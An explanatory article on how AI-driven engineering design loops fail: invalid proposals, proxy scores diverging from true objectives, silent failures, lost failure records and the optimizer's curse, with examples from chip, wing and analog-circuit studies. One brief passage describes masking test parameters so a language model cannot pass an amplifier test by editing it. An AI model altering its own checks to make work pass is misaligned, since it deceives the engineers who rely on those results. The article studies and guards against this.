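# Reliability of AI-driven automated design loops

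## What is an automated design loop, and where can it fail?

An automated design loop is a repeated cycle in which a learned model proposes an engineering design, an evaluator tests it, and the result informs the next proposal. The evaluator may be a program, a simulator or a physical test. Engineers have long done this by hand. For example, they draw a bracket, load it, see where it bends and thicken it there. Software can now take over these steps, including proposing the designs, and go through thousands of them before a person looks at one. Researchers and companies use such loops to design computer chips, mechanical parts, structures, aerodynamic shapes and program code.

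The loops fail in four main ways. They propose designs that nobody can build or run, optimise a score that differs from what the engineer wants, mark designs as finished without evidence, and lose or misuse the record of what has already failed.

One small example can illustrate all four. Architecture 2.0's *Running the Lighthouse Loop* (2026), a chapter of an online book on computer design by Vijay Janapa Reddi of Harvard University, sets the task of choosing a processor for mobile extended reality (virtual- and augmented-reality devices). The processor must finish each video frame within 8 milliseconds and use no more than 3 watts. Reddi made up the numbers to teach the method.

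### One turn of the loop

A turn starts with a proposal. The proposer reads what the loop already holds (the task, the limits, the results so far) and puts forward a candidate, which is one design before anyone has accepted or rejected it. The example has three:

- a vector extension, which gives the main processor instructions that work on many numbers at once;
- a loosely coupled accelerator, a separate block of fast arithmetic circuitry that has to fetch its data across an interface;
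- a shared-memory block, specialised circuitry that uses the same on-chip memory as the main processor.

Next comes a check that the candidate is legal. Architecture 2.0's *Architectural Claims and Design Loops* (2026) defines the design space as

$$\mathcal{D} = \{x \in X : \text{no rule of the task, the tools or the fixed limits excludes } x\}$$

where $X$ is everything the proposer could possibly emit. A candidate outside $\mathcal{D}$ is an invalid proposal, and so is one that the evaluator cannot process at all. In the example every candidate must run existing software for RISC-V, an open instruction set, so a faster processor that breaks that software is out before anyone asks how fast it is.

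A legal design needs well-formed parameters, which a script can check instantly. It also needs wires that fit on the chip and signals that arrive on time. Architecture 2.0's *Tools as Architecture Environments* (2026) points out that violations of these physical requirements often appear only after hours of layout work. The loop then has to trace the late failure back to the proposal that caused it.

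Candidates that pass get a quick score, in this example from a formula that counts arithmetic operations and leaves out most of the delay and energy of moving data. The true objective is what the engineer wants from the design in use, which here is low delay and low energy for the whole system. The formula's output is a proxy objective, a score that is easier to measure and that the loop optimises in place of the true objective. A stricter test follows, in this case a simulation-style estimate that includes memory traffic.

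| Candidate | Delay in ms, cheap score | Delay in ms, stricter estimate | Energy in mJ, cheap score | Energy in mJ, stricter estimate | Average power in W, stricter estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector extension | 7.6 | 9.5 | 22 | 24 | 2.5 | too slow |
| Loosely coupled accelerator | 4.5 | 8.8 | 12 | 28 | 3.2 | too slow and over the power limit |
| Shared-memory block | 6.0 | 6.5 | 16 | 18 | 2.8 | goes on to further study |

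The accelerator easily ranks first on the quick-to-compute score but last on energy. Architecture 2.0 attributes the extra 16 millijoules to roughly a hundred megabytes crossing the interface per frame, at on the order of a hundred picojoules per byte. (Those figures give 10 millijoules, so they match only to the order of magnitude.) The shared-memory block hardly changes because its data never leaves the chip.

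By the quick estimates in the table, all three candidates meet the deadline and average under 3 watts (energy divided by time). A loop that stopped at those estimates would have picked the accelerator with no sign of a problem.

In the last two steps, the loop makes a decision and records it. It rejects any candidate that misses a limit the engineers set beforehand, and it stores every trial (the candidate, its evaluation and its outcome), including crashes. The accelerator's entry contains an identifier, the generator version, both sets of estimates, the limits it missed and the reason. This failure record is meant to prevent re-proposal, which means putting forward a candidate that the loop has already tested and rejected under the same conditions.

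Architecture 2.0 condenses what passes between the steps into one line:

$$s_{t+1} = \mathrm{Update}(s_t, a_t, o_t, e_t, d_t)$$

The state $s_t$ is what the loop holds at turn $t$, the action $a_t$ is the proposal or tool call, and the observation $o_t$ is the result. The evidence entry $e_t$ adds what someone would need to audit the observation, such as tool versions and settings, and $d_t$ is the decision to accept, reject, revise or ask for a stronger test. This notation is mainly for bookkeeping, and it makes omissions easy to spot. Many working scripts, for example, keep only $a_t$ and the best $o_t$.

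### Three kinds of proposer

Architecture 2.0's *Loop Patterns Across the Stack* (2026) sorts automated design loops into three families by what proposes the designs. Engineers can combine these families.

The oldest of these approaches pairs a surrogate model, which is a learned predictor of the evaluator's result, with a search method. Engineers run the slow evaluator on a sample of designs, fit the surrogate to the results, and use the search method to screen many candidates using only the surrogate's predictions. They then run the real evaluator on the few most promising candidates and refit the surrogate with the new results included. When one evaluation is a three-day layout run, this may be the only way to consider more than a handful of designs. However, a surrogate can predict well inside the region its data covers and fail outside it. Architecture 2.0's *Methods for Generation,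 Prediction, and Optimization* notes this limit for predictions of delay and energy.

In reinforcement learning, the proposer builds a design through a sequence of actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that well-rewarded sequences become more likely. Architecture 2.0 cites PrefixRL, a system whose arithmetic circuits shipped in graphics processors, and a better-known result on placing blocks on a chip, which other researchers still dispute. The method depends on the reward, which combines delay, power, area and correctness into one number. Architecture 2.0 therefore recommends that tools return raw cycle counts, areas and test failures, and that a separate step evaluate them.

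The third kind is a language-model agent that calls engineering tools. It writes the design as text (program code, a circuit description, a script for a drawing program), runs a compiler or simulator on it, reads the error message and tries again. Google used a repair loop of this kind when it moved its data-centre software from x86 to Arm processors. This is the only measured, deployed case in Architecture 2.0. The loop accepted a fix only if the program built and its tests passed, and a monitor pulled jobs that crashed or ran slowly on the new machines. Without tuning, the tool repaired about a third of the broken tests, and engineers who knew the code handled the rest.

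### Where the four failures sit

The book presents a framework with illustrative cases. The processor case can show where the four failures enter a loop, but the book does not measure how often any of them happens.

Invalid proposals enter the loop at the first step. The worked turn has none because Reddi wrote its three candidates by hand. A real generator would also produce accelerators that existing software cannot use, or that look well formed but fail at layout.

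The accelerator's win on the cheap score is the second failure, a proxy objective parting from the true one. It would be fair to object that the example is rigged, since its author chose the numbers. But the August 2026 edition of the chapter, Architecture 2.0's *Closed-Loop Design Execution* (2026), replaces the example with others, and one of them is a simulator study that did run. It compared rectangular grids of arithmetic units on a score equal to total cycles divided by average utilisation. A 16-by-64 grid tied exactly with the standard 32-by-32 grid, at 13,917 cycles each. The simulator's logs also held 409,726 memory writes for the first grid and 204,863 for the second. The score had no term for memory traffic, so a loop that read only the score would have treated the two as equals. (These are simulated counts, and nobody translated them into energy.)

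The third failure can affect even the winning design. Suppose an agent stops at the table above and declares the shared-memory block finished. The block meets both limits, 8 milliseconds and 3 watts, but it shares memory with the main processor, and each may hold its own copy of the same data. A timing simulation cannot establish that those copies stay consistent. That requires model checking, an exhaustive search through the states the hardware can reach. If the chip sometimes computed with out-of-date data, it would be a silent failure: a design that builds or runs, that the loop declares finished, and that misses at least one requirement. Architecture 2.0 therefore advances the block only to a detailed circuit study.

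The defence against silent failure is verification, which means checking a design against its stated requirements without relying on the proposer's word. Architecture 2.0's *Feedback, Evidence, and Trust* (2026) makes independence the defining property: a check counts only if it could have rejected the claim. Writing from outside chip design, Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation* that some requirements seem so obvious to engineers that nobody writes them down, so a check against stated requirements will miss them. They also expect people to look less carefully as errors become rarer, which makes the remaining errors harder to catch. This prediction isn't based on experiments with design loops, but it fits what psychologists know about automation bias.

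The loop can also fail when it records results. If it drops the accelerator's entry, the next run will compute the same quick score, rank the same accelerator first and repeat the same simulation. An entry that is too broad can rule out designs that nobody has tested. The stricter estimate ruled out a *loosely coupled* accelerator on one workload, but an entry that read simply "accelerator: rejected" would also bar untested, tightly coupled ones. Architecture 2.0 observes that hardware can look slow because the compiler produced poor code for it, so a rejection isn't always the design's fault.

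These failures can make one another worse, as an extension of the example with invented numbers shows. Say the engineers now want to explore fifty accelerator variants with a surrogate. Forty run normally in the simulator, and among them a wider interface always goes with a shorter delay. The other ten crash because their interfaces are too wide for the simulator's memory model. The script around the simulator saves only completed runs, so it keeps no record of the ten invalid proposals.

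The surrogate now learns from forty examples in which wider interfaces were faster, with no data showing where the trend stops, so it predicts that the widest interfaces will be the fastest. The search method scores designs by those predictions, so it picks the next batch from the region where the simulator crashes. If the loop still has a strict test to run, only that batch is wasted. If it has used up its budget and reports the design the surrogate ranks highest, the user gets a design that has never run. The fault began with a missing log entry, not a malfunction in any single component. This is why Architecture 2.0 lists labels for invalid actions and rejected regions among the things that determine what a model may infer from design data.

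### How much a loop may do alone

The obvious remedy is to run the strictest test on everything, and the obstacle is its price. Architecture 2.0 gives representative ranges for chip design, which a real project would replace with its own:

| Kind of test | Time per result | Results a project can afford |
|---|---|---|
| Formula or surrogate model | milliseconds to seconds | thousands to millions |
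| Detailed simulation of the processor | minutes to days | tens to hundreds |
| Circuit synthesis and layout | hours to weeks | a handful to tens |
| Prototype, finished chip or field data | weeks to years | a few |

Failed and invalid runs use up the same budget as good ones, so the more of the budget each test uses, the fewer mistakes a loop can discover by making them. The harm from an undiscovered mistake depends instead on whether anyone can undo the decision.

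A loop can, for example, change a compiler setting, an option that controls how a compiler translates a program into machine instructions. It can then rebuild the program, run the tests, time the result and restore the old setting if the program got slower. A wrong guess wastes minutes, so a person has little reason to approve each change. Even here the quick test can mislead, since code that runs faster on one size of input may run slower on another, but the next measurement can reveal the problem and the change can still be undone.

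A manufactured chip is at the other extreme. The masks, the stencils that print the circuit onto silicon, cost an estimated tens of millions of dollars for a leading-edge design, and Architecture 2.0 stresses that the company spends this before it can measure a single wafer. According to Architecture 2.0's *What the Architect Owns*, a bug found afterwards means a new version of the chip, which costs millions of dollars and adds months of delay. Architecture 2.0 therefore lets automation tune compiler settings with some review, but requires independent evidence and a named, accountable person for anything that finalizes the masks.

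Software changes can also have effects that are hard to reverse. Architecture 2.0 retells the case of Knight Capital, a trading firm that put new code on seven of its eight servers in August 2012. The eighth began sending unintended orders into the market, and the firm lost about 440 million dollars in roughly 45 minutes. No learned model was involved. The firm could change the code back as easily as any compiler setting, but it could not easily reverse the trades.

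Cheap checks also limit how much time a loop can save. Let $f$ be the fraction of decisions that a cheap, independent check can settle correctly, $c_{\text{cheap}}/c_{\text{hi}}$ the cost of that check relative to the expensive one, and $\epsilon$ the overhead of passing the remaining cases upward. Compared with a loop that sends every decision to the expensive test, Architecture 2.0 bounds the speed-up by

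$$S \le \frac{1}{(1-f) + f\,(c_{\text{cheap}}/c_{\text{hi}}) + \epsilon}$$

The one-third figure for the Google repair tool gives an $f$ of about 0.3. Even if the quick checks and the overhead took no time, the speed-up could not exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.4. With an $f$ of 0.9, the limit would be 10. The formula does not include the number of candidates, so a proposer that produces a thousand times as many designs of the same quality does not raise the limit.

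The bound is Amdahl's law, a standard result about speeding up part of a computation, with the variables renamed. Reddi concedes that the number of candidates is absent from it almost by definition. A better proposer can still help by needing fewer attempts or by offering designs that are easier to judge. The word "correctly" matters because the arithmetic-only formula, if allowed to approve designs, would have passed the accelerator instantly. That would have looked like a quick decision, but the problem would have surfaced at the layout stage or, worse, in the finished chips.

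## Why do design loops propose designs that cannot be built or tested?

A proposer can output any design its format allows, but the designs that work usually fill a small, irregular part of that range. A wing generator, for example, outputs a list of numbers. Almost any list describes a surface, but many of these surfaces crease or twist too sharply for an airflow simulator to process. Searching for high scores makes the problem worse because the highest predicted scores often belong to shapes unlike any that engineers have tested.

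### Four kinds of invalid proposal

A malformed proposal is one that breaks the required output format. *SABLE* (Li and Kim, 2026) connected language models to the commercial software that engineers use to design analog circuits, which handle continuously varying voltages instead of ones and zeros. At each turn, the model had to return a structured text object with new sizes for the circuit's parts. A script checked the values without needing a simulation, accepting one such as "500u" (500 millionths) and rejecting one with a unit such as mA attached.

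A well-formed proposal can still break a rule that engineers wrote down beforehand. *BaCO* (Hellsten, Souza et al., 2022), which presents a program that tunes compiler settings, gives the example of tiling, in which a compiler cuts a long loop into blocks. The loop's length must be a multiple of the block size, so a loop of 1,000 steps can use blocks of 50 but not of 48. Checking divisibility can catch this error before anything runs.

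A hidden constraint is a limit that nobody gave the loop and that becomes apparent only when a tool fails. In Hellsten and colleagues' example, a compiler setting produces a program that compiles but then crashes because it needs more memory than the graphics processor has.

*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) recorded how often this happens when search programs and AI agents design wings for flight just below the speed of sound. Each wing is described by 38 numbers. To evaluate a wing, a script first builds a mesh, a grid of small cells filling the air around it. A flow solver then computes the airflow at three speeds between Mach 0.79 and 0.85, tilting the wing each time until it produces the required lift. The score is the geometric mean of the three lift-to-drag ratios, and a wing gets a score only if all three runs succeed. An evaluation averages about 30 processor-core hours,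 and each search may use up to 32 evaluations.

Of 6,629 requests for an evaluation, 4,009 (60%) returned no score. Meshing stopped without a result in 2,173 cases, and the mesh program rejected the shape in another 557. The flow solver timed out or hit an error in 1,251, and 28 requests failed in other ways.

Whether a wing fails depends on the software as well as the wing's shape. When Yang and colleagues set the mesh program to use 129 layers of cells instead of 81, it produced a mesh for 605 of the 1,913 failed shapes they could recover. A mesh doesn't guarantee a usable airflow result, but the test shows that failure in this loop doesn't prove a wing can't be meshed, let alone built.

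An invalid design is hardest to notice when it still gets a plausible score. The wing searches can also use AeroTransformer, a surrogate model that predicts a wing's score in about a second. It was trained on simulations that had converged, and it returns a score for any wing, including those that the full simulation cannot process. One agent first chose a wing swept back by 47.7 degrees, with a predicted lift-to-drag ratio of 20.6. That was higher than the 18.2 that agents of its type eventually averaged on the same task, but the mesh program rejected the shape.

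Full simulators can have the same problem. Architecture 2.0 warns that a simulation can finish without crashing even when the simulated hardware is invalid, because the settings may lie outside what the simulator can model. In such cases, the loop has no error message to learn from.

### How rules compound

Even a proposer that rarely breaks any single rule can produce mostly invalid designs. If a design must satisfy $n$ independent rules and meets each with probability $p$, then

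$$P(\text{valid}) = p^n, \qquad 0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

If a proposer meets each of 20 rules 95% of the time, about 36% of its proposals are valid. With 100 such rules, the share drops to 0.6%. To make 90% of proposals valid under 20 rules, the proposer would have to meet each one about 99.5% of the time.

Real rules are seldom independent, and this can change the overall failure rate considerably. Among 3,845 requests for wings with an acceptable mesh, the three airflow runs failed 19.3%, 19.9% and 23.3% of the time. If these failures had been independent, about 50% of the wings would have had no score. Yang and colleagues measured 31.9%, because a wing that failed at one speed was more likely to fail at another.

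Rules can also conflict, which makes the product too optimistic. Li and Kim first planned to test an amplifier under five combinations of manufacturing variation, temperature and supply voltage. In trial runs, no component sizes kept enough gain when slow transistors were combined with low temperature and low voltage. They dropped the two most extreme combinations because the task would otherwise have had no solution.

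### Masking, repairing, rejecting and penalising

Masking removes illegal options before the proposer chooses. Li and Kim let the language model change 8 named variables in one circuit and 19 in another. These variables did not include the supply voltage or the amplifier's test signals, so the model could not pass the test by editing it.

Masking requires someone to know the rule and write it down correctly. If the mask is too strict, it also hides good designs, and the loop never runs a trial that would reveal the mistake. A design chosen from legal options can still fail. One model changed only permitted variables and ended with an amplifier that, in the worst case, shrank the signal several thousandfold (a gain of −74.8 decibels).

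Repair turns an invalid proposal into a valid one, either with a script or by sending the proposer an error message. In Li and Kim's loop, a malformed answer triggers one request for a corrected version, and a second malformed answer ends the run.

Repairing proposals with a script can corrupt the record. Suppose a script changes a block size from 48 to 50 so that it divides the program's loop evenly. If the design loop then stores the running time under 48, the surrogate learns to associate 48 with a time measured at 50. The log should include both the original proposal and the repaired one.

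Repair can also go too far. *Method Roles* (2026), a chapter of Architecture 2.0, allows an automated method to fix a malformed file but not to loosen a timing or power limit that the design violates. Changing such a limit requires an engineer's explicit approval, recorded in writing.

With rejection, the loop discards an invalid proposal and generates another. When 36% of proposals are valid, it needs about 2.8 attempts for each valid one. The extra attempts add little time if a script can check validity, but a lot if only the slow evaluator can reveal the problem. In the wing searches, each of the three airflow runs could take up to two hours, and a run that timed out used all of that time without producing a usable result.

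Comparisons between methods depend on whether rejected designs count against each method's budget. *ArchGym* (Krishnan, Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) offers a common interface through which different learning methods can drive chip simulators. Architecture 2.0 argues that such an interface must state what happens after illegal parameters, failed runs and timeouts. If crashes count against one method's budget but not another's, the final scores are weak evidence of which method searches better.

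Penalising gives each invalid design a bad score and lets the search continue. This is easy to add to an existing optimiser, but it uses one number to record both whether a design is valid and how well it performs. Suppose two valid programs run in 10 and 12 milliseconds and the loop records a crash as 1,000. A surrogate that fits a smooth curve through those values will predict slow times for valid programs close to the crash, which may include the fastest ones. If the penalty is small, the search may keep returning to designs that crash.

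Hellsten and colleagues similarly argue that handling hidden constraints separately lets the search distinguish a slow program from an invalid one. Of the 14 earlier tuning programs they reviewed, four did this, but none of those four also supported known constraints.

### Learning where designs are feasible

The alternative to a penalty is a feasibility model, which predicts the probability that a design will be valid. BaCO fits one surrogate to the running times of valid programs and another model to whether programs ran. The second model needs data from both successes and failures, so a loop that deletes its records of crashed runs cannot use this method.

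To combine the two predictions, engineers can use constrained Bayesian optimisation. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation is a search method for expensive tests. Its surrogate gives each untested design a predicted result and an uncertainty, and the search then tests the design with the highest expected improvement. If lower results are better, $t$ is the result to beat and $y$ is the uncertain result of testing design $x$, then

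$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}[\max(0,\, t - y)]$$

An invalid design cannot improve on anything. Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, therefore multiply the expected improvement by the probability that the design is valid:

$$a(x) = \mathrm{EI}(x) \times \Pr(x \text{ is valid})$$

Suppose one compiler setting has an expected improvement of 10 milliseconds but only a 0.2 chance of running. Another has an expected improvement of 4 milliseconds and a 0.9 chance. Multiplying each improvement by its chance gives 10 × 0.2 = 2 and 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, so the loop tests the safer setting first. It would test the riskier one first only if that setting's chance of running rose above 0.36.

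Known rules fit into the same formula. Gelbart and colleagues give the example of a chemistry loop in which some mixtures of reagents explode. The engineer supplies a function that sets the probability to 0 for those mixtures, so that the loop does not have to discover by experiment which ones explode.

The loop uses the formula to choose what to test next, but choosing a final design requires a stricter condition. Gelbart and colleagues require each constraint to hold with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, where the user chooses $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.05, the setting with a 0.9 chance is worth testing, but the loop should not recommend it until further evidence raises that chance to at least 0.95.

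The multiplication also assumes that a design's gain and validity are independent. Suppose the expected improvement of 10 comes from two equally likely outcomes, a gain of 20 and no gain. If the program crashes whenever it would have gained 20, the true expected gain is 0, but the formula still gives 2. The rule also leaves out the value of the information a crash would provide about the boundary.

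A larger practical problem is that feasibility models can fail on the designs a search proposes. Yang and colleagues trained three standard classifiers on 4,544 wings from an existing dataset. They measured each by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failing wing as riskier than a randomly chosen working one, where chance is 0.5. The classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.71 on held-out wings from the dataset, but 0.41 to 0.75 on 3,840 wings that optimisers had proposed. On the low-lift task they scored 0.41, 0.50 and 0.52, so their predictions were useless there. Part of the drop may come from mismatched labels, because wings in the dataset and the benchmark were tested under different flight conditions.

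So a loop has to learn from its own failures as it runs, and what it can change in response matters. Yang and colleagues compared five optimisers, running ten searches with each optimiser at each of three lift settings. Three of the five use CMA-ES, a method that samples a group of designs and then shifts its sampling towards the better ones. The table shows how many searches ended with a working wing.

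| Method | What test results can change | Low lift | Medium lift | High lift | Mean lift-to-drag ratio of working wings, medium lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, no feedback | nothing | 0/10 | 4/10 | 5/10 | 33.2 |
| CMA-ES, selection only | the order of tests from a fixed list | 0/10 | 4/10 | 5/10 | 33.2 |
| CMA-ES, feedback-guided | the order of tests and new proposals | 6/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 33.0 |
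| Differential evolution, feedback-guided | the order of tests and new proposals | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 31.1 |
| SMAC3, with penalties for failures | new proposals | 9/10 | 7/10 | 6/10 | 17.0 |

The selection-only method had a feasibility model but did no better than the method without one. It could choose only from 64 designs that the surrogate had picked in advance, and in many searches none of those it tried worked. The feasibility model helped when it could also influence new proposals. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feasibility modelling, because the feedback-guided methods also spread their surrogate calls across the search instead of using them all at the start.

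SMAC3, a standard Bayesian-optimisation package, found much worse wings. This can't be attributed to the penalties alone, because SMAC3 also had no access to AeroTransformer and started without the 62 earlier results that the other four methods received.

### Recovery after a failed test

Language-model agents can respond to failure more flexibly than a fixed optimiser, for example by writing a new check. Yang and colleagues compared three agent strategies, all using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. An open-ended agent chose its own procedure. A reflection agent wrote a short analysis after every result. A planning agent drafted four two-step plans, executed the first step of the most promising one and then planned again.

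The study ran 90 episodes (separate searches) and compared the strategies after four tests in each. This gives 270 pairs of consecutive tests, three per episode, and the earlier test failed in 64 of them. After these failures, the next test succeeded in 19 of 27 cases (70%) for the open-ended agent, 10 of 20 (50%) for planning and 15 of 17 (88%) for reflection.

Each agent was recovering from its own failures, and some failures are easier to fix than others, so these counts can't be used to rank the strategies or to conclude that reflection helps agents recover. A wing that works at two speeds and times out at the third may need a small change, while one that never meshes may need a new shape. An agent that takes few risks may therefore have fewer failures, and ones that are easier to fix.

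The cases also overlap, since the 27 open-ended cases came from 21 episodes and the 20 planning cases from 14, so a single difficult search could count several times. The software around the agents also had to rescue unfinished or badly formatted answers in six planning episodes, three reflection episodes and no open-ended ones. To rank the strategies, researchers would need to run each one many times from the same failed wing and history.

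A successful test after a failure doesn't necessarily mean progress either. One planning agent designed a wing that scored 28.52, then two that failed to mesh. It then wrote a check on the quality of the surface triangles, and its next wing avoided the failure but scored 28.55, almost no improvement over the first.

Another agent responded to its failures more systematically. It had increased a wing's sweep and thinned its root in the same step, and the simulation timed out. After a nearly identical design also timed out, the agent went back to its best wing so far and changed only the sweep. The new wing scored 16.35, up from 16.04. This suggests that the thinner root contributed to the timeouts, though one case cannot establish that.

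Minimizing failures may also be the wrong goal. On the high-lift task, 85% of the open-ended agent's first four tests returned a score, but only 62.5% of its first 16 did. Over the same period, its average best result rose from 27.8 to 29.8. Some of the better wings may closely resemble shapes that the tools cannot process, and an agent that avoided every failure would then miss them.

### Invalid proposals, missed targets and broken test software

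A run can fail for reasons other than an invalid proposal. Li and Kim gave eleven language models two tasks, a 20-gigahertz oscillator and a two-stage amplifier, with up to 15 turns for each. They recorded why each of the 22 runs ended.

| Reason the run ended | Oscillator | Amplifier | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All targets met | 7 | 4 | nothing |
| Turns ran out with a target missed | 3 | 6 | valid proposals, inadequate circuit |
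| Repeated malformed answers | 0 | 1 | invalid proposals |
| Error in the model service or its client software | 1 | 0 | fault outside the design |

The full taxonomy has eight categories. Three cover valid proposals that do not reach the targets: a missed target in general, the special case of a circuit running at the wrong voltages or currents, and a model that keeps submitting the same failing design. Two cover illegal output, which is either a malformed answer or a request for the chip manufacturer's confidential data. Another two cover errors in the model service and crashes of the test software. The last is a security problem, in which a model's earlier reasoning could carry confidential text into a later prompt.

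Only one run in 22 ended because of invalid proposals. That count doesn't show how often models made invalid proposals, because it records how runs ended and not what happened on each turn. A model that sent a malformed answer, corrected it and then met every target would be counted only as a success. The loop also masked many illegal actions in advance. Each model ran only once per task, so another attempt could easily change the totals.

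The boundary between an invalid design and a missed target can be unclear. One model's oscillator never oscillated in the worst case, so the simulator could not measure a frequency. Li and Kim count this as a missed target, but a loop that needs a number for every trial would have to treat it as a failed evaluation. In a clearer case of a missed target, the simulator evaluated an amplifier properly. Its gain was 51.8 decibels, well above the required 45, but it was unstable and would have oscillated.

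Each fault needs a different response. Malformed answers need a better format or a mask, while missed targets need better design decisions. If the test software fails, the loop should rerun the same design and leave the feasibility model unchanged.

The wing study lacked that last step. During the longer open-ended searches, ten evaluations failed in the grading service before any simulation began, and the system counted them against the agents as inconclusive tests. One agent submitted the same wing five times during the outage. Yang and colleagues later re-evaluated the five wings involved, and three worked. One scored 18.39, better than the 18.35 its search had reported as its best result.

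## Why can the best-scoring design be a poor one?

A design can obey every rule, run in every tool and get the highest score, and still serve the engineer badly. *Method Roles* connects this problem to Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put into its best-known form in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In design loops, the three main causes are random error in the scores, a surrogate model that predicts poorly on unfamiliar designs, and a drawback that the score leaves out. Each cause needs a different remedy.

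### Selecting on error

Suppose a loop scores 100 candidates with a noisy test, such as a short simulation with random inputs. Each score is the candidate's true quality plus an error:

$$S_i = Q_i + E_i$$

Suppose the designs' qualities and the test's errors are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1). The test is unbiased, meaning its errors on any given design average zero.

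The variances of quality and error add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the top score averages 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.55. Quality and error have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of any given score:

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S = s] = \frac{s}{2}$$

The winner's expected quality is only 1.77, while the best quality among the 100 candidates averages 2.51. On average, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by 1.77, and the loop loses 0.73 in quality because it often picks the wrong candidate.

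Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and showed that it occurs even when every estimate is unbiased. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post about their paper, gives a short proof that does not need normal distributions. Let $k$ be the candidate with the highest score and $m$ the one with the highest quality. Then $S_k \ge S_m$ and $Q_k \le Q_m$, so

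$$Q_k - S_k \le Q_m - S_m$$

The right-hand side averages zero because the test is unbiased. The left-hand side, the engineer's surprise on learning the winner's true quality, must therefore average zero or less, and it averages zero only if the loop always picks the best candidate.

The winning design falls furthest short of its estimate when the candidates are nearly equal. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three alternatives whose estimates had errors with a standard deviation of 1. The winner's average shortfall was 0.85 when all three had the same true value, 0.54 when the true values were 1 apart, and 0.07 when they were 3 apart. The original paper gave the second figure as 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. A loop that refines one promising design produces many near-equal variants, so its shortfalls should be large relative to the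 noise.

More search makes the overstatement worse but still improves the pick:

| Candidates | Expected top score | Expected quality of the winner | Expected best quality available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) prove a more general limit. If the errors average zero and extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected overstatement among $N$ candidates is at most $2\sigma\sqrt{\ln N}$. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises this limit by only 41%.

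Rare, enormous errors can make the winner much worse. Suppose one test in a thousand has a glitch that adds 100 to the score. Among 10,000 candidates, about ten will have glitched, and the winner will almost certainly be one of them. The noisy test is then effectively choosing among ten designs instead of 10,000, so the winner's expected quality falls from 2.7 to about 1.1.

### Correcting the winning score

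Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with what the engineer expected before the test. If qualities have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_Q^2$, and errors have variance $\sigma_E^2$, the corrected estimate in the normal case is

$$\hat{Q}_i = \mu + \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}\,(S_i - \mu)$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls every score towards the average. In the example it halves each score, so the winner's 3.55 becomes a more realistic 1.77. The order of the candidates stays the same, so the loop still picks the same design and loses the 0.73.

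Shrinkage changes which design ranks first only when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose design A scores 3.0 with an error variance of 4, and design B scores 2.0 with an error variance of 0.25. Shrinkage reduces these scores to 0.6 and 1.6, so the loop should choose B.

The correction is accurate only if its assumptions about the spread of qualities and the size of the errors are accurate. If the qualities had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the top score among 100 would average 2.80. Halving that score would give an estimate of 1.40, but the winner's expected quality would be only 0.56. Engineers can estimate the spread from the results of past designs, but a small or unusual set will give a poor estimate. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, note that when companies test website changes on random groups of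 users, the effects of the changes chosen for launch are also often overstated. They too use shrinkage to correct the estimates.

Measuring every candidate more times improves both the choice of design and the estimate of its quality. If the loop tests each of the 100 candidates four times and averages the results, the error variance falls to a quarter, and the winner's expected quality rises from 1.77 to 2.24. Retesting only the winner takes fewer tests and gives an unbiased estimate of its quality, because the new result played no part in the selection, but the loop may still have picked the wrong design. Both methods require errors that are independent between tests, so neither helps with a simulator that always returns the same number for the same design.

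### Searching outside the data

A surrogate model's errors depend on the design rather than being random draws that average out, and they tend to grow as designs become less like those in its training data. Suppose the true quality of a part is $4x - x^2$, where $x$ is one of its dimensions, and engineers have tested many designs with $x$ between 0 and 1. The straight line that best fits those results is about $3x + 0.17$.

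| $x$ | Surrogate's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 3.17 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 6.17 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 9.17 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 12.17 | 0.00 |

The line is never off by more than 0.17 inside the tested range. But the search method keeps increasing $x$ because the line keeps rising, and after the first few steps beyond the data, which improve the part, further increases ruin it. Shrinking all the scores by the same factor would not help, since the largest $x$ would still rank first.

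This problem is most serious in offline model-based optimisation, where the loop must find a better design from a fixed set of past results without running new tests. The review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, 2025) uses the term "objective hacking" for a search that exploits a model's errors in regions without data. The usual measures of accuracy can miss these errors. One is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true results that the predictions explain, where 1 is perfect. For example, if 10,000 designs have true values spread evenly from 0 to 1, a surrogate could predict all of them exactly except the worst, which it ranks just above the best. Its $R^2$ would be about 0.999, but it would pick the worst design. Ma and Zhao prove that such cases exist for any $R^2$ below 1.

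Ma and Zhao also tested how often this matters in practice, using tasks small enough to know every true answer. In one, they trained a classifier with each of 576 settings and fitted surrogates to some of the results. Two linear surrogates, built by the same procedure, overstated the quality of about a quarter of randomly chosen settings by more than the allowed 5% of the range. They then repeatedly drew 1,000 random settings and selected the one each surrogate scored highest. One surrogate never overstated the selected setting by more than the allowance, and the other always did. The results differed because only the second surrogate ranked overstated settings near the top, which an average over random settings doesn't show.

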